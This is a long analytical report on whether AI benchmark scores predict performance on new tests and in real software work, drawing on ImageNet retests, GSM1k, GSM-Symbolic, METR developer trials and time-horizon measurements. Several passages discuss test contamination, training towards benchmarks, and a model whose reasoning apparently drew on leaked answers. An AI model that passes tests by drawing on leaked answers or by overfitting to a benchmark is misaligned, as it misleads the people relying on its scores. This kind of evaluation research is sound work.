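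### Predicting new scores from old ones

If every model loses about the same amount, old scores can predict new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for this pattern in more than 3,000 trained image models and a wide range of changes to the test, including satellite pictures from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. In many cases the models fell close to a straight line

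$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on the later satellite pictures.

In the published ImageNet results, a line through the scores of two models, the old winner and AlexNet, comes close to predicting the new-test scores of two others. It predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old test and 67.0% on the new one. For a method older than deep learning, it predicts 25.3%, and the method scored 24.1%.

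Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines appear. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each model $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the converted scale, accuracy on any test is then a straight-line function of skill, so accuracies on two tests are straight-line functions of each other. A harder test lowers every score but keeps the models in the same order. This assumes that one skill governs performance on both tests. If the new test draws on something that only some models have, the ranking may change.

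Miller and colleagues found cases like this. They trained models to recognise tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on slides from the new one. When they added one kind of random noise to small pictures, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. On the wildlife photographs, models that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line from models that had not. This last result matters for language models, whose developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data.

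### Fresh school mathematics

GSM8k is a benchmark of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions, which anyone can download. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to test whether models had learned the GSM8k questions and not just the mathematics. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept them private.

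The ImageNet retest showed that a new test can easily turn out harder than the old one, so the difficulty checks matter here. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, also did about equally well on both sets.

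Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. For a model that gets about 80% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points, so the largest falls are real but many small ones may not be. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing. Because the losses were unequal, unlike those on ImageNet, a model that had overfitted could rank above an equally good one that had not on the original problems. The overfitted models could still do a lot of the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

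### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Because writing new problems by hand is slow, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They ran 25 models on these 5,000 questions, then made harder variants with extra steps and a variant with a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one question with such a clause, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and several models subtracted the five kiwis described as "a bit smaller than average".

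| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Changing only the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the best models' scores. For the other models, researchers dispute whether the drop is more than chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact and found a significant drop for most models. Critics replied that this score comes from a sample, and that a test allowing for this finds no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions. However, 21 of the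 25 models scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their results on the new versions, which is a reason not to dismiss the drop altogether. But those models share training data and were tested on the same 100 questions, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence.

The irrelevant clauses caused losses far too large for this dispute to matter. They also separated models that the original questions could not. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tied on the original questions but were 9 points apart with irrelevant clauses and 16 points apart with two extra relevant clauses. When most models score about 95%, the benchmark tells us almost nothing about their order, so there may be no ranking to carry over. The scores alone do not settle whether such errors also show that models cannot reason.

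Those models date from 2024. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of change on newer ones, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each question in 24 versions that had changes such as rewording, different worked examples and random added text. They counted the questions on which a model gave the same answer all 24 times. Average accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in this consistency. On an easy benchmark that asks whether film reviews are positive, models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer all 24 times on 81% to 94% of questions.

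Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust on a task once they master it. Part of this link is automatic, since a model that is nearly always right must also be nearly always consistent. To allow for this, the researchers compare the models with one that makes its errors at random, but real errors cluster on hard questions, and that clustering alone would make a model more consistent than the random one. The link also has exceptions, which matter when choosing a model. On one reading test, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b differed by 1 point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The researchers left out closed models and did not change numbers or add misleading clauses, so the study does not show how current leading models would do on the kiwi question.

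### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Contamination can make a ranking meaningless. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained language models with fewer than 250 million parameters, tiny by current standards, directly on public test questions. One model scored 89.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, while the leader on the public ranking had 80.9%. The same model scored less than 3% on nine other tests. The researchers cheated deliberately to show a worst case, and any fresh test would expose it.

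Ordinary contamination is harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k's test questions, as a sign that it had been trained on them. Models more likely to do so tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.36 (1 means the same order and 0 no relation). One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. A family of models whose developers had found a few GSM8k questions in its training data hardly overfitted at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data resembling the benchmark, or had chosen which version of a model to release by its benchmark score.

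Training on similar problems differs from contamination because the model isn't trained on the test questions themselves. It is a legitimate way to make a model better at school mathematics, but it can make a school mathematics benchmark a misleading comparison of general arithmetic ability. Suppose that models A and B are equally good at arithmetic in general, and that A's developer then adds thousands of school problems to its training. A now gets 80% on the benchmark and B gets 70%. A will still lead on new school problems, because it was trained on that type of question, but its lead may vanish on a firm's invoices, which neither model was trained on.

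In the essay *Compass and certificate*, Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) as evidence that unequal training towards the test task distorts rankings between model families. Koyejo adds that the ImageNet result offers no reassurance about this problem. The models in that retest had mostly learned from the same fixed set of pictures, so there was little room for unequal training. Language models differ much more in how far they have been trained towards a test task. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test questions can also raise scores on unseen ones, which blurs the boundary between this kind of training and contamination.

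### Does a translated test rank models correctly?

English benchmarks are often translated for use in other countries. Translation changes the language, but the questions may still leave out what people in those countries would ask about. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, separated these issues by comparing machine-translated MMLU with tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means that two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.51 means about 75%.

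| Test written in the local language | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Shared models in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 |
| Estonian exam questions (a smaller set) | 0.72 | 3 |
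| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 |

Rankings agreed best where the local test covered the same sort of school and professional knowledge as MMLU. But the models ranged from fewer than 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Thellmann and colleagues tested whether the translated score helped to predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores on the Swedish exams, but only 0.9% on the Danish citizenship tests, despite the tau of 0.82. For facts about Sweden, they found no significant gain.

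The test of facts about Sweden was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the poor agreement may come partly from the format. The confidence interval for that tau is also wide, from 0.25 to 0.74. The overlap in the top five is probably more useful to a buyer than either correlation, since a buyer choosing among leading models doesn't need help ruling out the smallest ones. A Danish authority that shortlisted five models on translated MMLU would have missed two of the five best on the Danish citizenship questions.

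### Rankings of agents

The evidence is mixed for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses eight agent benchmarks to test how well results on a selection of tasks predict results on the full benchmark. The order of the agents was stable across different ways of testing the predictions, but predictions of their scores became much worse. This supports using fewer tasks to compare agents on the same benchmark. The paper also gives reasons to distrust the absolute scores even when every task is run: the tasks are a convenience sample, the harness affects the result, and an earlier audit found that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks could give credit for incorrect work or to agents that lacked the intended ability.

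Rankings agree less from one benchmark to another. Patel and colleagues report that Exgentic, a 2026 study by Bandel and colleagues, found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. A ranking on one benchmark is a good guide to the ranking on another when the correlation is 0.85, but a poor guide when it is 0.32. The range alone is not enough to determine whether the low correlation is due to the tasks, the harnesses or small samples.

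Rankings seem to carry over better between tests with similar tasks. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of visual understanding for agents, agreed only moderately with three general benchmarks on how models rank, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.67. Its spatial planning questions agreed much better with an interactive test of physical tasks, with a correlation of 0.895 across 12 models. That is a small sample, but the result matches the pattern in the translated tests.

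Hidden questions can also change a ranking within one contest. Patel and colleagues describe a 149-team competition in which agents worked on industrial maintenance. For planning, public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For execution, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range ran from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result resembles the ImageNet retest, where scores also fell, but the rankings held less well. The execution result is too uncertain to show that rankings don't carry over to hidden questions, though a correlation as high as ImageNet's is unlikely.

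### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers them broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Stable rankings would explain a good part of that progress. A researcher who always keeps the better of two methods will improve even if both scores are 12 points too high, as long as the order is right. Stable rankings are little help to critics who want to know whether a system is fit for use, because the best system available may still not be good enough.

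Koyejo argues that the two sides have different uses of the same score in mind. Developers use it as a compass to guide their work, while people outside the project use it as a certificate that a system is ready. A developer who misreads the compass may waste a training run, but a wrong certificate usually harms users who had no say in the test. A company can try a system before relying on it, whereas a regulator often has to set a standard in advance, and developers will then optimise for it. Koyejo concludes that each use needs its own evidence, and that nobody yet knows how to build a general certificate for open-ended AI systems.

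If a regulator had required 75% accuracy on ImageNet, at least the top 30 models would have passed on the original test and none on the rebuilt one, even though the two tests ranked the models almost identically. The rebuilt test is therefore good evidence that ImageNet can be used to choose between image models but not to certify them.

How far a ranking of language models can be trusted depends on which models are being compared. A developer comparing two versions of one model, trained on nearly the same data, is working under conditions close to those of the ImageNet retest. Those conditions don't apply to a buyer comparing products from different companies, because one company may have tailored its training more to the test, and the leading products are often too close for a benchmark to separate. The buyer has more reason to trust a ranking that also holds on new questions similar in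 content and format to the intended use.

Certification needs an estimate of the score level itself, on the cases and by the standards of the target setting. GSM1k shows that a level can hold on new questions, since the leading models scored about as well as before, but its problems closely matched the old ones. A certifier also cannot use the drop from an earlier retest as a standard correction. Subtracting 11.8 points from the old ImageNet scores would have given the right average for one of the three new test sets, but an average 14 points too low for the set with the most easily recognised pictures.

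## Why did coding benchmarks and studies of developers disagree?

A retest with new questions keeps the benchmark's format and scoring rule. Studies of whether AI saves software developers time on their own work move much further from the benchmark. In early 2025, the results of such work seemed to contradict the benchmark scores. AI systems could fix about half of the faults in SWE-bench Verified without help, but in a trial, experienced developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use those systems. The benchmark and the trial had different standards of success and compared the AI with different things. The models of the time were also too unreliable to help experts much.

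### The 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that studies AI abilities, ran the trial mentioned in the first section with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and typically contained more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A 50/50 random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the tasks were defined before the draw, using AI could not make developers look more productive merely by adding lines of code or splitting one job into several. When developers used AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Even when AI was allowed, they could choose not to use it if they expected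 it not to help.

The trial estimated the change in working time,

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1.$$

The developers took 19% longer with AI, and METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The data fit anything from almost no effect to a severe slowdown, but not the savings that developers and experts had predicted. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them a similar amount. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

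In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. Part of that difference arose because slightly harder tasks happened to be assigned to the AI group. The 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' forecasts.

Benchmark scores were much more encouraging. METR puts the best models of the time at 40% to 52% on SWE-bench Verified. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) lists 49% for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Earlier trials with developers had also been encouraging. In one by Peng and colleagues, people with AI finished a simple web server in 56% less time.

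A system that fixes half of all faults can still slow people down. As described in the first section, the average time saved per task is $pt - c$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that are acceptable, $t$ is the time the task takes without AI, and $c$ is the time spent on prompting, waiting and checking. For a two-hour task, the average length in the trial, a 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes. To produce that slowdown, $c$ must have been about 83 minutes if half of the attempts were acceptable, or about 35 minutes if only a tenth were.

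The screen recordings fit the lower success rate better. According to Becker and colleagues, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a 143-minute task, that is about 19 minutes, not counting time spent on prompts. This estimate is rough, because some of the time the AI added was probably recorded as ordinary testing and debugging. Even so, it suggests that developers could use far fewer of the AI's attempts than the benchmark score implied.

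### Code that passed the tests but was not finished

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR ran an AI agent on tasks from the trial itself to see whether it would succeed there as agents had on benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone in a basic harness, attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions, and it passed all of a task's tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

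METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project's main code without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or faulty documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or similar matters. One of the four did not implement the main function correctly.

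The 38% fits the model's benchmark results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's other tasks, so a success rate somewhat below 50% on 1.3-hour tasks is no surprise. Judged by automatic tests, the trial's tasks were not unusually hard. The success rate dropped sharply when people judged the same code by the project's full standard.

That drop does not explain the slowdown, however. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Doing the whole task by hand took about 78 minutes. Starting from an unfinished draft would therefore have saved time if prompting the agent and understanding its code took less than about 36 minutes. These estimates are very rough, and the repair times may be too low, because the reviewers could compare each draft with the finished human solution,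 which developers in the trial did not have.

### What maintainers would accept

The August study was small, and its reviewers did not maintain the projects. In March 2026 METR published the larger study mentioned in the first section, which found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches (proposed code changes) that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for each decision.

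Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so some rejections say little about the code. To measure this, METR slipped in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A model as good as the original developers could therefore expect about 68%, and METR divided every acceptance rate by that figure:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{rate for AI patches}}{\text{rate for human patches}}, \qquad \frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

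Maintainers accept 68% of the human patches, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time does half as well as the humans. Test scores don't need to be adjusted for the human rate in this way, because the human patches pass the tests by definition.

The adjustment reduced the average gap between test scores and acceptance rates from 35 points to 24, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 patches, the true human rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would adjust a 34% acceptance rate to between 42% and 62%. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the standard error suggests, but a gap clearly remains.

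AI also did much better in this study than in the August one, in which none of its work was mergeable. The human patches in this study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study, and METR told the maintainers not to expect new tests. The two results would be compatible even without these differences, because if maintainers accepted half of all test-passing patches, they would still reject four in a row about one time in 16.

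METR also checked whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose by 9.6 points a year more than acceptance rates did, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. When METR included only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For the scikit-learn project, it was reversed. The reasons for rejection were more informative. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, acceptance hardly improved, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. A developer would have found such patches easier to repair, and counting acceptances doesn't capture that improvement.

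METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompts might also have fixed many style problems. The study used a single harness, and its newest model dates from 2025. METR's *Notes*, an index of its shorter research pieces up to November 2026, lists no repeat with later models. The study is good evidence that passing the tests was easier than getting a patch accepted, but it does not show how many patches current agents could get accepted after a round of comments.

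### Experts working on familiar code

A benchmark score measures what a system does alone, whereas the trial compared a developer using AI with the same developer working without it. The same AI can add less when the developer is already hard to improve on. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers knew their projects well, the projects were large, the AI's output was unreliable, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge that the work required, and the developers had too much faith in AI.

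Developers rated their experience with each type of task in the second half of the trial, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew well. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours on a tool he had never used before. Another described a line of code that had to stay so that older data would still work, but the model had no access to that information. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers had selected faults with clear descriptions, so fixing them required less of this background knowledge.

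Reliability was poor too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the developers often had to make major changes to AI code. They were free to work without AI but kept using it even though it slowed them down, perhaps because they believed it was helping.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is only suggestive. The trial's 246 tasks were barely enough to measure one overall effect, and too few to compare subgroups reliably. The evidence against some other explanations is stronger. For example, developers who already knew Cursor saw a similar slowdown, and only 3 of 54 screen recordings showed someone using AI on a task where it was forbidden. The result might still have been different with much longer practice or a better harness.

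### Why the repeat trial settled little

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a more varied group of developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial's data were unreliable. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%), where negative numbers mean less time. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence that AI saved time.

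The selection of people and tasks was a bigger problem than chance. Some developers had come to find AI so useful that they would no longer work without it, but a trial of this design requires them to do so for half of the tasks. The table shows the likely effect of each problem on the measured saving.

| Problem | What happened | Effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| Missing developers | More developers refused to do half of their work without AI | Too small, because those who expected most from AI stayed away |
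| Withheld tasks | 30% to 50% of developers kept back some tasks they did not want to do by hand | Too small, because AI probably helps most on those tasks |
| Lower pay | METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 | Too small, because low pay gave people less reason to join or to submit such tasks |
| Unfinished tasks | Some developers completed fewer of the tasks on which AI was forbidden | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest ones |
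| Several agents at once | Developers did other work while an agent ran, and struggled to report their time | Too small if they counted the waiting, too large if they left out time spent supervising |
| Different quality | Some developers wrote more or fewer tests and documents when they had AI | Unclear, because the finished work was not the same |
| Different choice of tasks | Developers picked work that suited AI | Unclear, because time saved on such work may be worth less than it appears |

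When developers withhold tasks from a trial, the results can leave out almost all of AI's benefit. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours either way. Together, the ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial compares 18 hours with 18 hours and finds no saving.

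METR therefore considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the true saving. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based partly on conversations with them, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much. The change since the first trial is somewhat better supported than the size of the current saving. The change from +19% to −18% is just over two standard errors, by a rough calculation from the two intervals that treats the trials as independent. However, only ten of the original 16 developers came back, which weakens the comparison.

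### Faults in the tests themselves

The studies of mergeable code found benchmarks too generous, but benchmarks can also be too strict. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified described in the first section, OpenAI found two main kinds of flaw. In 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. In one such task, the original human change had repaired three faults, and the tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one.

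If a system failed all 82 or so flawed tasks, it could score at most 84%. The best published score was already 80.9% when OpenAI reported its audit, so further gains could be weak evidence of ability. Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning contained details of the software's release notes.

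OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found that some tests rejected correct work, while others covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, yet leading models had reached 80.3%, so at least about 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Because the two kinds of error move scores in opposite directions, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not give the models' true scores.

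METR's merge study does not necessarily contradict the first audit, although its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI had deliberately selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and bad tests are more likely among those. A patch that fails a flawed test may also still be wrong. With only 27 tasks, METR's data are compatible with tests rejecting valid fixes on up to about 19% of tasks.

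These faults make the 2025 disagreement harder to explain. If the tests wrongly failed some good patches, the models of the time could fix more bugs than their scores showed, and one would expect them to have helped developers more. The slowdown must have had other causes.

### Measurements since the trials

Newer studies avoid the problem of asking people to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

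Everyone in the pilot did the same task, so nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the advantage of one model over another, not the total benefit of using AI. It also used a single task with an outcome, running time, that a computer can measure. In this respect it is closer to a benchmark than to the original trial, where the work had to satisfy a project's reviewers.

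For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had sped up Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Because the team measured progress by benchmark performance on tasks with clear answers, the assessment cannot establish whether benchmarks predict time savings in messier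 work.

Other data suggest that gains shrink between writing code and releasing a product. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research from MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and submissions for review by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute this to the fact that people still have to review and test the code. The amount of code gives little idea of how large or small the benefit is. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge implies they have become more than twice as productive. That is far less than eightfold, but far more than the 20% rise in releases.

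Even time saved can be a poor measure of AI's benefit once AI changes what people choose to do. METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work. If a developer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the saving on this new task is 90%. But if the chart was worth only an hour's work, the developer has gained almost nothing compared with spending that hour on the old work. The first trial largely avoided this problem by having developers choose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, but this works less well as developers adapt their plans to AI.

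### Standard, context, workflow or ability?

The difference in scoring standards has the most direct evidence, because METR applied both standards to the same patches. The success rate roughly halved when the patches were judged by maintainers rather than by automatic tests. This removes much of the reason to expect AI to save developers a lot of time, but it does not explain why they would lose time. By METR's repair estimates, even a submission that failed the tests left a developer with less work than starting from scratch.

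The work of using AI can turn that smaller benefit into a loss. Developers had to write prompts, wait, read code they had not written and sometimes throw it away. They also misjudged when this was worthwhile. If they had known how long the AI-assisted work was taking, they could have used AI only where it helped, and the slowdown might have disappeared even with the same model.

Developers' familiarity with the code probably mattered too, but the second trial gives some reason to doubt it. The new developers in that trial included people from smaller and younger projects, where AI should have helped more. Yet their estimated time saving was 4%, compared with 18% for the returning developers. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the intervals overlap widely and developers may have differed in which tasks they withheld. Still, familiarity with the code is not an established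 cause of the whole slowdown.

Model ability also explains part of the disagreement. The estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup, even though they were still experts and nothing suggests that their projects had become less demanding. The most likely reasons are better models, better agents and more skill in using them. The models of early 2025 could often fix the core of a bug, as the benchmark indicated, but could not reliably produce the rest of what a mature project requires. A firm that uses current agents should therefore not expect its developers to be 19% slower, but it still has to find out how much of the agents' work its reviewers will accept and how long the checking takes.

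## Do results carry over from one kind of work to another?

Most of the detailed evidence on AI at work comes from software, so people often use it to judge what AI can do in other jobs. The evidence of improvement seems to carry over better than the specific success rates. AI has improved in almost every field that researchers have tested, but success rates vary greatly between fields. Even the ranking of the leading models can change with the tasks.

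### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, is the best-known attempt to turn software results into a general measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them all. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

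METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 0.6$. It should then succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. To find tasks on which it succeeds 80% of the time, one has to go down to about 24 minutes.

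The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. An AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

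The estimates are imprecise, especially for strong models. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already pass most of it. METR now calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, because the set has too few tasks that models at that level fail.

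### Messier tasks and other fields

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In most jobs, people also have to deal with colleagues, and no program can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result, as when maintainers would not merge code that had passed its tests. METR also bases its task lengths on the times of people who were new to the task. If a job takes a firm's own expert half an hour but would take a newcomer two hours, a model with a two-hour horizon has only about an even chance of doing it.

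Since most real work is messy, there is a case for making the messier tasks the headline result. How much this would change the picture depends on whether AI improves at the same rate on clean and messy work. Suppose the horizon is $k$ times shorter on messy tasks but doubles every $d$ months on both. Messy work then lags by

$$d \log_2 k \text{ months}.$$

If AI's time horizon is four times shorter on messy tasks than on clean ones, and both horizons double every seven months, performance on messy tasks lags by 14 months. Forecasts based on clean tasks would then be 14 months too early for messy ones, but would get the rate of progress right. If AI improves more slowly on messy tasks, the lag keeps growing and the forecasts get the rate wrong too.

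METR applied the same method to fields outside its main task set and found similar exponential growth, but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. For visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen and click on it, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at perceiving what was on the screen. A model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes on such tasks. At METR's long-run doubling time of six to seven months, this gap corresponds to a lag of roughly three to four years.

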